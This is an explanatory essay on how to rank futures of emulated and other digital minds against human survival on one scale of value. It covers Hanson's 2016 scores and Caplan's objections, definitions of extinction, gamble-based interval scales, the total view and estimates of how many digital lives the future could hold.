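# Ranking futures of digital minds against futures of human persistence on one scale of value

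## The futures being compared and what a common scale requires

Whether the world is better for having humans in it, and by how much, is an old question in ethics. A newer version also considers minds that are not biological humans. Suppose that copied human minds, or other minds running on computers, came to do most of the world's work and perhaps outlived the human species. That future might be better or worse than one in which humans carry on alone, or one in which everyone dies and no other minds follow. Ranking such futures is a problem in the theory of value, or axiology, the part of ethics that deals with which outcomes are better than others, as distinct from what anyone ought to do about them. In 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan put the problem bluntly when he asked his colleague Robin Hanson to score several such futures from 0 to 10. Such scores mean little unless one knows what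 each future contains and what the numbers measure.

### Ems and the em economy

A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience, meaning that it feels like something to be that system. Philosophers disagree about whether any computer could have such experience. The em, short for brain emulation, is the kind of digital mind that has been described in the most detail. It is a working software copy of a particular human brain, and it thinks and acts as the original person would. Other digital minds might be engineered without copying a human, and they could be far stranger than ems.

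In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes cheap brain emulation and uses standard economics, physics and computer science to work out what would follow. Most of the consequences come from copying. An employer can train one emulated mind, or em, for a job and then run a million copies, each of which starts with the same memories and then diverges. Competition among so many workers pushes pay down towards the cost of running one more. Hanson estimates that employers would need ems from only about a thousand human originals, and a similar number of useful tweaks to their minds, before nearly all wages fell to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Ems are poor in that sense, but they need not know hunger, sickness or physical pain. They may work twelve hours a day, and they spend their leisure in comfortable virtual worlds.

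A typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed, so it experiences a thousand years in one calendar year. The economy doubles every few weeks, and Hanson suggests, from the pattern of earlier economic eras, that the whole em era might last only a year or two by the calendar. Most ems are temporary copies that do a short task, often lasting a subjective hour, and then end. Biological humans lose most jobs and live comfortably on the margins for as long as the em civilisation stays stable. Hanson assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and that other forms of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. Technology may well develop in a different order, but that doesn't affect the question of value, which is about how good such a world would be, not how likely it is.

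### Six futures

Six futures cover most of what is in dispute.

- Human persistence: biological humans continue without ems or comparable AI until they die out naturally.
- An em economy with humans alive: ems do nearly all the work at near-subsistence pay, and biological humans live on at the edge of their society.
- An em economy after biological humans die out: the same society of ems, with no human organisms left.
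- A machine economy without experience: computers run industry, science and trade as busily as ems would, and none of them feels anything.
- A flourishing digital civilisation: digital minds lead lives that go very well, free of the pressure that holds ems near subsistence.
- Extinction without successors: humans die out and no beings that matter morally take their place.

Some pairs on this list isolate a single issue. The two em economies differ only in whether biological humans survive, so any gap between their scores measures what biological humanity adds. An em economy with no humans left and a machine economy without experience could look identical from the outside, so anyone who scores them differently is putting a value on experience. Whether the unfeeling machine economy is any better than extinction without successors depends on what gives a being moral status, meaning that its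 interests count in their own right. Many philosophers think the capacity for good or bad feelings is both necessary and sufficient. Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that others think preferences may be enough, even without consciousness. On their view, a world of unfeeling machines with aims of their own might still contain something that matters.

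Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, also sets some ground rules. All the futures share the actual past, so nobody has to decide whether history so far has been worth it. Every being with moral status counts, including animals. And extinction should be compared with a history in which its cause is absent, not one in which the same disaster arrives slightly later. He illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which a young woman absent-mindedly steps in front of a bus and is killed. If we compare her death with a story in which the bus only maims her and she dies a few weeks later, it looks like a small misfortune. The sensible comparison is with a story in which the bus never hits her.

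How humans die out should also be separated from the value of the world that follows. If ems killed the last biological humans, those deaths would be terrible on almost any view, whatever one thought of the society that came afterwards. The resulting worlds are easier to compare if we imagine that humans dwindle peacefully, say because they choose to have fewer and fewer children.

### When is humanity extinct?

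The term "extinction" needs defining, even though its meaning may seem obvious. Mogensen describes a far future with no human organisms but with billions upon billions of emulated minds, each derived long ago from a scan of some member of *Homo sapiens*, and each with a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. Many people will see this future as very different in value from the empty planet that the word "extinction" brings to mind, which suggests that the biological species may be the wrong thing to track.

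Mogensen argues that the right definition of humanity depends on why one cares about its survival. People who want to conserve humanity as something valuable that already exists will look for likeness in body and mind to those alive now, and will not count radically altered descendants as human. People who care about the values that govern the future can accept even very alien descendants, provided that each change along the way, especially each change in values, could be endorsed. The choice of definition therefore partly determines how the futures rank. Mogensen notes that the difficulty shrinks if one asks only about near-term survival, because the end of humanity and the end of *Homo sapiens* would then almost certainly coincide. A comparison that includes em economies cannot be limited in this way.

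Critch and Krueger (2020) met the same problem in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* while looking for a concrete goal for safety research that nearly everyone could share. They chose human survival because people argue less about it than about what makes a catastrophe "global". They then had to ask whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but human emulations went on operating, and they cited Hanson's scenario as one way this could happen. They left the question open because they suspected the answer would make little difference to most current approaches to safety. That is a fair reason for a safety researcher to move on, but anyone scoring outcomes needs an answer, because it may decide whether a world of emulations sits at the zero point of the scale or far above it.

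The ambiguity caused problems in March 2025, during a week-long debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. The motion was that extra effort should go into reducing the chance of "our" extinction before improving the futures in which "we" survive. In a footnote to *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), Toby Tremlett explained that "our" meant all intelligent life originating on Earth, because most of the value in expected futures probably lies in worlds where digital minds flourish. After readers raised awkward cases, he clarified that it would not count as extinction if conscious AI systems had killed all the humans but were living good lives. On the reading offered in the later discussion, a takeover by intelligent machines with no moral worth would count as extinction.

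One participant ignored the footnote and voted on the ordinary meaning of "extinction". Another objected that people who disagree about what is morally valuable would now also disagree about what counts as extinction, and asked how to classify an AI system in which only a small part had moral worth. A third proposed keeping "human extinction" for the end of the whole human lineage, including uploaded minds. That leaves four definitions, which classify the same two futures differently.

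| Extinction means that there is… | Em economy after biological humans die out | Machine economy without experience |
|---|---|---|
| no living *Homo sapiens* | Extinction | Extinction |
| no member of the human lineage, ems included | Survival | Extinction |
| no intelligent life of Earthly origin | Survival | Survival |
| no human and no morally valuable successor | Survival, if ems matter morally | Extinction, if moral worth requires experience |

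*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) adopts the definition in the last row. That definition explains the cumbersome label "extinction without successors". It suits a scale of value better than the biological definition does, because it identifies an outcome by what would matter about it. Its drawback, which the forum participant noticed, is that nobody can apply it without first deciding whether ems matter morally.

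### From a ranking to a scale

An ordering ranks futures from best to worst but does not measure how much better one is than another. For some purposes that is enough. But suppose two people both rank a flourishing digital civilisation above human persistence, and human persistence above extinction without successors. They could develop a technology that is equally likely to lead to the flourishing civilisation or to extinction. If human persistence is nearly as good as the digital civilisation, the gamble is a terrible one, but if human persistence is only slightly better than extinction, the gamble is well worth taking. Two people who agree on the ranking can therefore still disagree about whether to develop the technology.

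What they lack is an interval scale, on which differences can be compared although the zero point is a matter of choice. Celsius is the familiar example. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and this remains true in Fahrenheit, where the same three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, as the Fahrenheit figures make plain. In general, if *v* is a set of values on an interval scale, then any rescaling

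*v′ = a·v + b*, with *a* greater than zero,

carries exactly the same information. The constant *b* moves the zero point and *a* changes the size of the unit, while the ratio of one difference to another stays as it was. To fix *a* and *b*, one gives definite numbers to two outcomes. These are the anchors, and every other future takes its place relative to them.

The distances themselves come from gambles, by a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made standard in the 1940s. Take a very good future B, extinction without successors E, and some future X that lies between them. Now compare X for certain with a gamble that yields B with probability *p* and E otherwise. When *p* is close to 0, certain X is better. When *p* is close to 1, the gamble is better. At some probability in between the two are exactly as good as each other, and that probability gives the value of X. With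 B at 1 and E at 0,

*v(X) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p*.

So a future is worth half as much as B if it is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between B and extinction. Someone who thinks an em economy with humans alive is as good as a 70 per cent chance of B and a 30 per cent chance of extinction scores it at 0.7. The comparison is about which prospect is better for the world, not what the judge would enjoy or may permissibly do. As Moorhouse and MacAskill stress, someone can assign these numbers and still hold that some ways of bringing about the best outcome are morally forbidden.

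Scoring a future W that is worse than extinction requires a small change to the method. Extinction now ranks between W and B, so *p* is the probability of B at which a gamble between B and W is exactly as good as certain extinction. Solving 0 = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × *v(W)* gives *v(W) = −p / (1 − p)*. If the gamble matches extinction at even odds, W scores −1. If the chance of B has to reach 90 per cent for the gamble to match extinction, W scores −9.

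### Four conditions on gambles

The method works only for views that meet four conditions, which decision theorists call axioms. In plain words, with A, B and C now standing for any prospects whatever:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
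- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble on A and C is better than a gamble on B and C at the same odds.

At least three of these axioms exclude views that people actually hold about the future of humanity, though they look harmless when the choice is between apples and oranges. For example, someone who finds ems so unlike us that their future is neither better than ours, nor worse, nor exactly as good, rejects completeness. No single probability can then represent how that person values the em future relative to ours.

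Continuity fails for anyone who gives biological humanity lexical priority, meaning that no amount of any other good makes up for its loss. Suppose someone thinks an em economy with humans alive would be somewhat better than human persistence, and an em economy without humans much worse than either. Continuity implies that the better outcome would be worth some small enough risk of losing the humans. If this person thinks no risk would be small enough, no ordinary number can express how much worse the loss would be.

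The philosopher Lara Buchak challenges independence, arguing that a rational person may give the worst outcomes of a gamble more weight than their probability alone warrants. Mogensen reports that she thinks it is not unreasonable, though close to the limit, to care five times as much about the bottom half of the possible consequences as about the top half. For a person with that attitude, a 50–50 gamble between a future worth 1 and extinction at 0 is worth one sixth. If this person considers another future exactly as good as the gamble, that future is also worth one sixth to them, but the standard method would record it as one half.

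Even for those who accept all four axioms, the numbers may not measure how much goodness a future contains. Consider the total view, on which a future's value is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone who lives in it. Suppose the gain in wellbeing from extinction to future X is 60 per cent of the gain from extinction to B. An adherent of the total view who is neutral about risk scores X at 0.6. Another thinks that caution is right when so much is at stake, judges certain X to be exactly as good as an 80 per cent chance of B, and so scores it at 0.8. They agree on every fact about wellbeing, and neither has broken an axiom. Mogensen explains that the axioms cannot settle their disagreement because, on the usual interpretation, the numbers are derived from comparisons of gambles, and there is no separate measure of goodness to check them against. He adds that the natural extension of the axioms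 to gambles with infinitely many outcomes puts an upper limit on the numbers. Total wellbeing seems to have no upper limit, so the numbers could not keep rising in proportion to it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill deal with this by defining value by the gamble, so that "half as good" means only "exactly as good as even odds". This definition is precise, and probably the best available way to put such different futures on one scale. But the resulting score reflects a judgement about risk as well as about how good the future is, and the score alone does not show how much each contributed.

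### The working scale from 0 to 1

Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction without successors the value 0 and a best feasible future the value 1. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, according to a well-informed estimate of the probabilities. Humanity would achieve it if events went exceptionally well, but it falls short of the best anyone can conceive. A few futures could therefore score above 1, and those worse than extinction score below 0. Moorhouse and MacAskill call any future above 0.5 "mostly great" and any above 0.9 a "eutopia", but crossing either threshold adds no extra value. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55.

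The zero on this scale stands for human extinction, which is not the same as a world without value. A human-made pandemic that killed every person would probably spare most other animals, and by Mogensen's account their descendants could live on for one or two billion years, until a brighter sun boiled away the seas. Depending on how their lives go, that world might contain a great deal of good or a great deal of suffering. If animal lives are good on balance, a lifeless Earth would score below 0. With illustrative scores of −0.2 for a lifeless Earth, 0.2 for human persistence and 0.8 for a flourishing digital civilisation, the digital future is four times as good as human persistence. If the zero is moved to the lifeless Earth, the two futures score 0.4 and 1.0, and the digital future is only two and a half times as good. The gap between them is 0.6 either way, so only the claim about multiples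 depends on setting the zero at extinction.

Each moral view also produces its own set of numbers. Two views can both put extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1, yet differ on how much is at stake between those points and on which feasible future is best. Similarly, dividing a score from 0 to 10 by ten gives a value on this scale only if the person who gave the score meant extinction without successors by 0 and a best feasible future by 10.

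## The scores Robin Hanson gave in 2016

On 13 June 2016, in a blog post on the economics website Econlib, Caplan asked Hanson to rate three scenarios on a scale from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise). They were Earth as it currently exists, the Age of Em as the book describes it, and the Age of Em if it ends in human extinction within one objective (calendar) year. Hanson replied in the comments the same day. He altered the questions, then gave scores of 2, 5 and 4.9.

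| What Caplan asked about | What Hanson scored | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Earth as it currently exists | Humans continue without any AI until they naturally go extinct | 2 |
| The Age of Em as the book describes it | Civilisation reaches the em stage and so has decent chances of continuing further | 5 |
| The Age of Em, with human extinction within one year | The same, except that biological humans go extinct a year later | 4.9 |

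Hanson complained about the wording. He took the question about extinction as a sign that Caplan wanted an integral over the value of the entire future, which is the sum of how well things go at every moment. A snapshot of the em economy in its sixth month would look the same whether or not the last humans were going to die in the twelfth, so their extinction affects the score only if the score covers what happens later. Earth then has to be scored the same way, but "Earth as it currently exists" describes a single moment. Hanson therefore replaced it with a whole history in which neither ems nor any other AI ever appears, so his 2 is a score for that history rather than for life in 2016.

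He also objected to "hell", because he did not know how many people suffer it or for how long. A thousand people in torment for a day and a trillion people in torment for a million years would both qualify as hell, but the second involves far more suffering. "Paradise" has the same problem, though Hanson did not mention it. He avoided the problem by taking 0 as the worst case and 10 as the best, without specifying what happens in either.

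Hanson justified the 5 by saying that a civilisation that reaches the em stage has decent chances of going on to something further. The score is therefore an average over several possible outcomes, not a mark for the quality of em lives. Even odds of a future worth 8 and a future worth 2 average out at 5, as do a three-in-eight chance of a future worth 10 and a five-in-eight chance of one worth 2. Hanson did not say what odds he had in mind, or how much of the total he expected from the em era itself.

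### What the numbers imply

If the scores lie on an interval scale, the differences between them can be compared. The arrival of ems then adds 3 points (5 − 2) and the loss of biological humans subtracts 0.1 (5 − 4.9), so the gain is thirty times the loss. An em future without biological humans scores 2.9 points higher than a human future without ems.

A gamble makes the exchange rate more concrete. Imagine two policies. Under one of them ems arrive for certain, and biological humans die out a year later. The other keeps biological humans safe but carries some risk that neither ems nor any other AI will ever appear. On Hanson's scores the two policies are equally good when that risk is one in thirty, since

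*(29/30) × 5 + (1/30) × 2 = 4.9*.

If protecting biological humans carried any greater risk of losing the em future, these numbers would favour letting them die out.

Caplan asked about extinction within a year because ems experience millennia in one human year. He made this point in his review of the book, which Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over a human year would be around 40 per cent. If every expropriation ended in extinction, which lowers Hanson's score by 0.1, that risk would lower the em future's expected score by only 0.04 points, to 4.96.

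The figure of thirty is imprecise. Hanson wrote the scores in a blog comment, and by 4.9 he may have just meant a little under 5. The ratio would be fifteen if he had written 4.8, and three hundred if he had written 4.99. But he clearly meant that the gain from ems is far larger than the loss of biological humans.

Caplan didn't ask Hanson to score immediate extinction without successors, and Hanson didn't offer a score. The worst case, at 0, is presumably worse than an empty planet, which would put extinction above 0. Without a score for extinction, readers can't tell how much better than extinction Hanson thought human persistence was. They also can't conclude that he thought the em future was two and a half times as good as human persistence, because scores can be compared that way only if 0 stands for no value.

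### Caplan's reaction and Hanson's rejoinder

Caplan reprinted the answers the next day, again at Econlib (2016), and wrote that they were what he had "expected and feared". He thought Hanson was treating imminent human extinction as a minor drawback of progress. Caplan was not at all worried that robots would wipe out mankind, but he thought that if they did, no event in history would have been worse, and even "an infinite population of ems" would do nothing to make up for it.

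That last remark could rest on the belief that ems feel nothing, so that an infinite number of them is worth no more than one. It could also rest on the belief that human survival has a value nothing can replace, however much ems feel. Caplan leans toward the first belief in Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, where he asks why mere simulations would be conscious. In a reply to Hanson, he grants that losing interest in biological humans once trillions of ems exist "makes sense if ems are literally conscious". The first belief is about which things have minds, so evidence or argument about consciousness could overturn it, but even proof that every em is conscious would not overturn the second.

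Hanson replied on 15 June with two comments under Caplan's post. In one, he took Caplan to believe that only creatures containing a great many atoms with exactly eight protons (oxygen atoms) can be conscious or matter morally, and called this a "bizarrely numerological moral theory". But people can doubt that computers are conscious without caring about oxygen, and the joke doesn't apply to the view that humans are irreplaceable.

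Hanson's other comment is stronger. He asked how Caplan could accuse him of indifference when he had said that the event would lower the value of the whole future from 5.0 to 4.9. If the total is huge, "which it is", then so is the harm. This is correct as far as it goes. If one point on the scale is worth a trillion good lives, losing biological humans is as bad as losing a hundred billion good lives, more than ten times the number of people now alive. A small share of the total can therefore be an enormous loss, and someone who believes the loss is enormous is not indifferent to it.

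But the same trillion applies to everything else on the scale. If losing biological humans is as bad as losing a hundred billion good lives, the arrival of ems is as good as gaining three trillion, and the ratio is still thirty to one. Caplan's complaint that Hanson treated extinction as a minor cost *of progress* was about that ratio. Using a larger unit does not answer the objection that the gain from ems cannot outweigh the loss of humanity, or that it would have to be far greater to do so.

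Caplan also accused Hanson of inconsistency. He was sure that Hanson would be horrified to see robots wipe out everyone he knew, and was puzzled that Hanson felt no need to reconcile this "near-horror" with his "far-optimism". But a person can be horrified by a massacre and still judge that the future as a whole went well. In a comment on the post, a reader named Jared proposed a case that helps to separate the two reactions. You wake up tomorrow and everyone in the world is in a computer, mentally unchanged, with robot bodies available at negligible cost. Biological humanity is gone, but there has been no massacre. Anyone who finds this much less terrible than Caplan's scenario was reacting largely to the killing. Another reader, Peter Gerdes, doubted that humans could stay extinct once ems existed, because scanning a brain looks much harder than assembling a human genome and synthetic sperm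 and egg cells. If he is right, ems in the 4.9 future could bring back biological humans whenever they liked.

### How the book evaluates the em era

In *Choices*, a chapter near the end of *The Age of Em*, Hanson had already asked whether the em world is a good or a bad scenario and whether we should encourage or discourage it. He first sets aside two groups of people. Many people care little about anything beyond the immediate future, and to them the em era is "a big zero" however it plays out. Others care mainly about the very distant future, so the em era matters to them mostly through its influence on later ages, a topic Hanson puts beyond the scope of the book. He considers only how to judge the em era itself.

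So the chapter cannot explain the 5, which Hanson justified by the chances of continuing beyond the em era. In *Finale*, a chapter on criticisms of his drafts, he reports that people who care mainly about the long-term future were disappointed that he covered only the next great era. They also rejected his argument that understanding the em era is a good first step towards understanding what follows it.

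Hanson starts his evaluation with the criteria that most people seem to use when they talk about a distant future. His evidence is a 2013 paper by the social psychologists Bain, Hornsey and colleagues. *Collective futures* reports eight studies, with 595 participants in total, in which people imagined society in 2050 after some change. In one study the world had mitigated climate change, in another abortion laws were looser, in a third marijuana was legal, and in each of the other five a particular religious group had become more powerful. Participants rated how the imagined society would differ from the present in its problems (such as crime and inequality), its development (such as education and technology), and the character and values of its people. The researchers compared these ratings with participants' current views and intentions, such as whether they meant to act on climate change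 or would vote for a Muslim politician.

Expected benevolence, meaning how warm and moral people would be, was the only expectation consistently linked to present attitudes across contexts once the researchers controlled for the others. *What About The Future Matters?*, on Overcoming Bias, includes extracts from the results for the other expectations. Participants were somewhat more likely to support a change that they expected to reduce crime, poverty and disease, but this effect disappeared after the researchers controlled for benevolence. Expected social development had a significant link with present attitudes in only one study. Values such as respect for tradition or equality had a significant link in half the studies, but their overall effects disappeared after the researchers controlled for other values.

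In *Choices* Hanson concludes that most people surveyed cared mainly about how honest, warm and friendly future people would be, and little about future population, pleasure, poverty, freedom or disease. He suggests that people think about the far future abstractly, and that abstract thought may serve partly to make a good impression on others, so people show their respect for social norms by hoping that future people will follow those norms. On his blog he called the result "pretty sad", since future people will care about many things besides their own benevolence. He also said he was not that happy with the study's statistics.

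His reading goes further than the study does. Bain and colleagues measured which expectations went with support for a reform, not how good people think a future would be. Someone who cares about poverty but expects legal marijuana to leave it unchanged has no reason to let poverty affect their view of legalisation. If people expect a kinder society to have less crime too, statistically controlling for kindness removes part of the effect of crime. Bain told Raw Story, for *Scientists find visions of a benevolent future society motivate reform* (2013), that other considerations mattered in particular contexts. Visions of technological progress influenced people's views on climate change, and visions of less crime influenced their views on marijuana.

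The result did not carry over neatly to another country either. Milfont, Bain and colleagues (2014), in *Examining How Projections About the Future of Society Are Related to Present-Day...*, gave the climate scenario to 162 students and 180 members of the public in Brazil, all of whom accepted that humans were changing the climate. Participants compared Brazil today with a Brazil of 2050 that had prevented significant climate change, on scales from −5 (much less common or typical than today) to +5 (much more). Ratings of benevolence had no independent link with participants' willingness to take actions such as signing a petition or joining a demonstration. Willingness was independently linked to expecting people to be more competent among the students, and to expecting social development among the general public. These links were weak, with neither the ratings of society nor those of character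 explaining more than 6 per cent of the variation in willingness.

Taken at face value, the benevolence criterion somewhat favors ems. Hanson forecasts that most of them will be old in subjective years and, like older people today, more trusting and agreeable and less likely to lie or commit crimes. But the participants in these studies imagined human societies a few decades ahead, and none of them weighed a trillion copied minds against the survival of their species. Their answers don't support a score of 5 for the em future, or 4.9 for one without humans.

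### Hanson's values and his forecasts

Before he gave Caplan any scores, Hanson said that he presents himself in the book as an expert on facts, not on values, and that his personal values should not be relevant to its quality. A few days later, in *My Questions For Bryan* on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he wanted critics to judge how well the book's hundreds of forecasts follow from its scenario and from standard academic theories, whatever value they placed on the scenario. He asked Caplan to rank him against tenured professors of social science, supposing they had taken on the same task. Caplan ranked Hanson at the 20th percentile for accuracy, arguing that employers would copy the most robot-like people and treat them as slaves, which would make at least 90 per cent of the book's details wrong. Hanson could not see how low wages, large cities or the use of copies that last only a few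 hours depended much on the personalities of the people copied.

Caplan also doubted that Hanson kept values out of the book. He accused Hanson of a motte-and-bailey, saying that he routinely paints the Age of Em in a favourable light, protests when challenged that he is only describing it, and resumes his advocacy a few days later. Caplan saw evidence of Hanson's values in his choice of material too. He thought a writer with no view on whether ems are people would have spent about half the book on biological humans, whereas Hanson spent more like 2 per cent. Hanson replied that very little happens to biological humans during the em era, which Caplan found bizarre, given that in Hanson's scenario they become fabulously rich almost overnight.

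Hanson is right that a forecast can be accurate whatever its author hopes for, but his scores depend on forecasts as well as values. Caplan argued that terror is an effective way to drive workers who cannot quit, even in complex jobs, and cited the scientists who built Stalin's nuclear weapons. Hanson thought threats of pain help only with the most routine and physical labour. If Caplan is right and ems are conscious, someone who shares Hanson's values would still have reason to score the em economy below 5.

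## The view that more minds living good lives make the better future, whatever they are made of

Hanson's preference for the em future over human persistence is easiest to defend on the total view, which ranks futures by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. The argument that a populous digital future can rank far above a human one on this view has four steps.

1. What a mind is made of doesn't matter in itself. A digital life with the same experiences as a human life is worth as much.
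2. Every additional life worth living makes the world better.
3. Digital hardware can support far more lives than human bodies can on the same energy and materials.
4. So a digital future can hold most of the value that is open to us.

The last step is to multiply the number of lives by their average wellbeing to get total wellbeing. A digital future with ten thousand times as many lives as a human one is therefore better as long as the average digital life is more than one ten-thousandth as good as the average human life.

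### What a mind is made of

The claim about materials has a moral part and a factual part. The moral part is that lives that feel the same from the inside are worth the same, whether the minds living them are made of silicon or carbon. Suppose surgeons discover that an old friend of yours has had a computer in her skull instead of a brain since birth, and we know for certain that she felt every joy and pain she ever told you about. Few people would conclude that her happiness had been worth nothing.

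The view's factual claim is that a computer could have feelings. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues for this in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). As far as neuroscientists can tell, neurons working together produce all our behaviour, and engineers are getting better at reproducing what neurons do. If they succeed completely, they could build a creature that acts just as we do by connecting artificial neurons in the right structure. Shiller concedes that people could still dispute whether it felt anything. But when an animal behaves like us because of similar cognitive processes, we take it to have similar experiences, and he thinks we should treat artificial minds the same way.

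That comparison supports the case for ems more than for other digital minds. Whatever process leads a human to report pain has a counterpart in that person's em. A chatbot trained on human writing may produce the same report through a quite different process, in which case its behaviour is much weaker evidence of experience. But the case for digital futures can hold even with considerable doubt about whether digital minds are conscious. Someone who gives ems only a one-in-ten chance of being conscious should cut the expected value of their lives to a tenth, which makes little difference to the ranking if there are thousands of ems for every human.

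### Whether a new life makes the world better

Unlike saving a life, creating a happy one doesn't help someone who already exists and is waiting for it. Many people therefore think it is good to improve lives but neither good nor bad to add new ones. If they are right, a trillion happy ems add nothing to the score of an em future.

Holden Karnofsky, in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as “deaths prevented”*, sets a utilitarian version of himself against a non-utilitarian one. The utilitarian supposes that humanity, if it avoids extinction, has a 1 per cent chance of eventually producing 10¹⁸ people, or 10¹⁶ in expectation. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million would then add 100 million expected lives, while someone who focuses on today's world might at best prevent 10,000 untimely deaths. The non-utilitarian replies that raising the odds that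 someone will exist does not benefit that person.

The utilitarian points out that we already care about people whose existence depends on what we do. Climate policy changes who meets whom and which children they have, so in the long run it leads to different people being born, rather than better lives for the same people. He then asks his opponent to compare three worlds, with wellbeing scored out of ten.

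- World A has 5 billion people at 8.
- World B has 5 billion people at 8.1 and another 5 billion at 7.
- World C has 10 billion people at 8.

B looks better than A, because one group of 5 billion is better off and the additional people have good lives. C looks better than B, because half the population gains a lot and the other half loses very little. So C should be better than A, although it differs from A only in having 5 billion more people. Someone who thinks adding people is neutral has to reject one of the two comparisons or give up transitivity. The totals for A, B and C are 40, 75.5 and 80 billion.

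Utilitarians also argue from the common belief that it is good to prevent lives so miserable that the people living them would wish they had never existed. Almost everyone accepts this. If such lives make a future worse but good lives add no value, any future with some risk of misery is worse than an empty one. If humanity has a 99 per cent chance of a flourishing civilisation and a 1 per cent chance of an equally populous dystopia, anyone who still wants humanity to survive seems to accept that the flourishing civilisation is at least about 1 per cent as good as the dystopia is bad. But people may want humanity to survive for the sake of those already alive, or so that science and art continue, without counting each new life as a gain.

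The three worlds are harder to explain away, but they show only that additional good lives make the world better. The total view also requires the value of those lives to add up without limit. Karnofsky's non-utilitarian suggests that extra lives might matter up to a point and then matter less. The utilitarian replies that enough of any benefit can outweigh everything else, so enough pleasant days at the beach can outweigh a tragic death. But that reply assumes that value adds up without limit, which is the point in dispute. Karnofsky sympathised with both sides. He wrote that if he had a billion dollars to spend, these arguments would move him to put a chunk of it, but probably not most of it, into reducing existential risk.

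### How many lives a digital future could hold

The best-known estimates come from *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He imagined that humanity had settled the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and contains roughly 10¹³ stars. With ten billion biological humans around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time. If each star instead powered computers performing 10⁴² operations a second, and a human mind needs about 10¹⁷, the same stars could run 10³⁸ minds, or 10¹⁵ for every biological human.

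Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* covers the whole future and a larger region of space. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online discussion guide to the book, Bostrom estimated that at least about 10⁸⁵ operations of computing would be available, enough for 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives. That allows 10²⁷ operations per life, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ a second for a century. His figure for biological lives is 10³⁵. In an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo (2022) gives the same two totals, citing a 2020 publication by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn. They estimate that humanity could reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars.

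The 2014 figures imply 10²³ digital lives for every biological one, but this ratio is unreliable because the two totals could be too low by very different amounts. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, explains that Bostrom meant both to be extremely conservative. For the biological total, Bostrom assumed only a billion lives per century in each star system, fewer than almost all estimates of what the Earth alone could support.

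Newberry estimated how many lives the future will hold in expectation, whereas Bostrom had asked how many it could hold. His overall estimate is about 10³⁰. He based it on several scenarios, each with a biological and a digital version. In the biological version of the Earth scenario, he assumes 11 billion lives per century for a million years, which gives about 100 trillion lives. In the digital version, 1 per cent of the Earth's sunlight powers roughly 100 trillion minds at once, each drawing 20 watts, as a human brain does. He applies similar reasoning to the Solar System, the Milky Way, and the affectable universe, which is the part we could still influence.

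| Estimate | Biological lives | Digital lives | Digital lives per biological life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom 2003, Virgo Supercluster at one time | 10²³ | 10³⁸ | 10¹⁵ |
| Bostrom 2014, whole future | 10³⁵ | 10⁵⁸ | 10²³ |
| Newberry, Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ | 10⁴ |
| Newberry, Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ | 10³ |
| Newberry, Milky Way | 10³⁵ | 10⁴⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| Newberry, affectable universe | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁹ |

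In every row, digital lives make up about 99.9 per cent or more of the combined total. But the sudden jump in the ratio at the Milky Way appears to be an arithmetical slip. Newberry says that he multiplies the Solar System's biological capacity, 2 × 10¹⁹ people, by the number of stars in the galaxy, which is at least 10¹¹. The product is 2 × 10³⁰, but he gives 10²⁵ and carries that figure over to the affectable universe. With the multiplication corrected, digital minds outnumber humans by somewhere around ten thousand to one on every scale. (The Solar System's lower ratio comes from rounding its lifespan up in one version and down in the other.)

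Even a ten-thousandfold digital advantage on Earth depends heavily on how many humans the planet could support. Eleven billion people sharing all its sunlight would have about 16 megawatts each, vastly more than a human body needs. Newberry mentions published estimates that the Earth could support hundreds or thousands of billions of people. With a thousand billion, the advantage falls to about a hundredfold.

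The assumption of 20 watts per digital mind is somewhat optimistic for current hardware. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) lists an Nvidia chip that draws 700 watts and performs up to 3.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Shiller uses 10¹⁵ operations a second as a rough equivalent of the human brain, so the chip needs about 200 watts for a brain's worth of computing. This figure assumes the chip runs at its peak rate and leaves out cooling, and nobody yet has the software to turn that computing into a mind.

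In the 2026 report, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller counts an AI system as a digital mind if it displays enough of five outward traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, an ability to find its way around a real or virtual environment, a capacity to learn and grow, and general intelligence. He leaves open whether any of these systems feel anything. Adding up likely uses, such as virtual friends, assistants and game characters, he arrives at median estimates of 4.8 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.34 billion in 2050. The mean for 2050 is much higher, at 12.1 billion, because a few unlikely scenarios have huge numbers of simulated people or AI workers.

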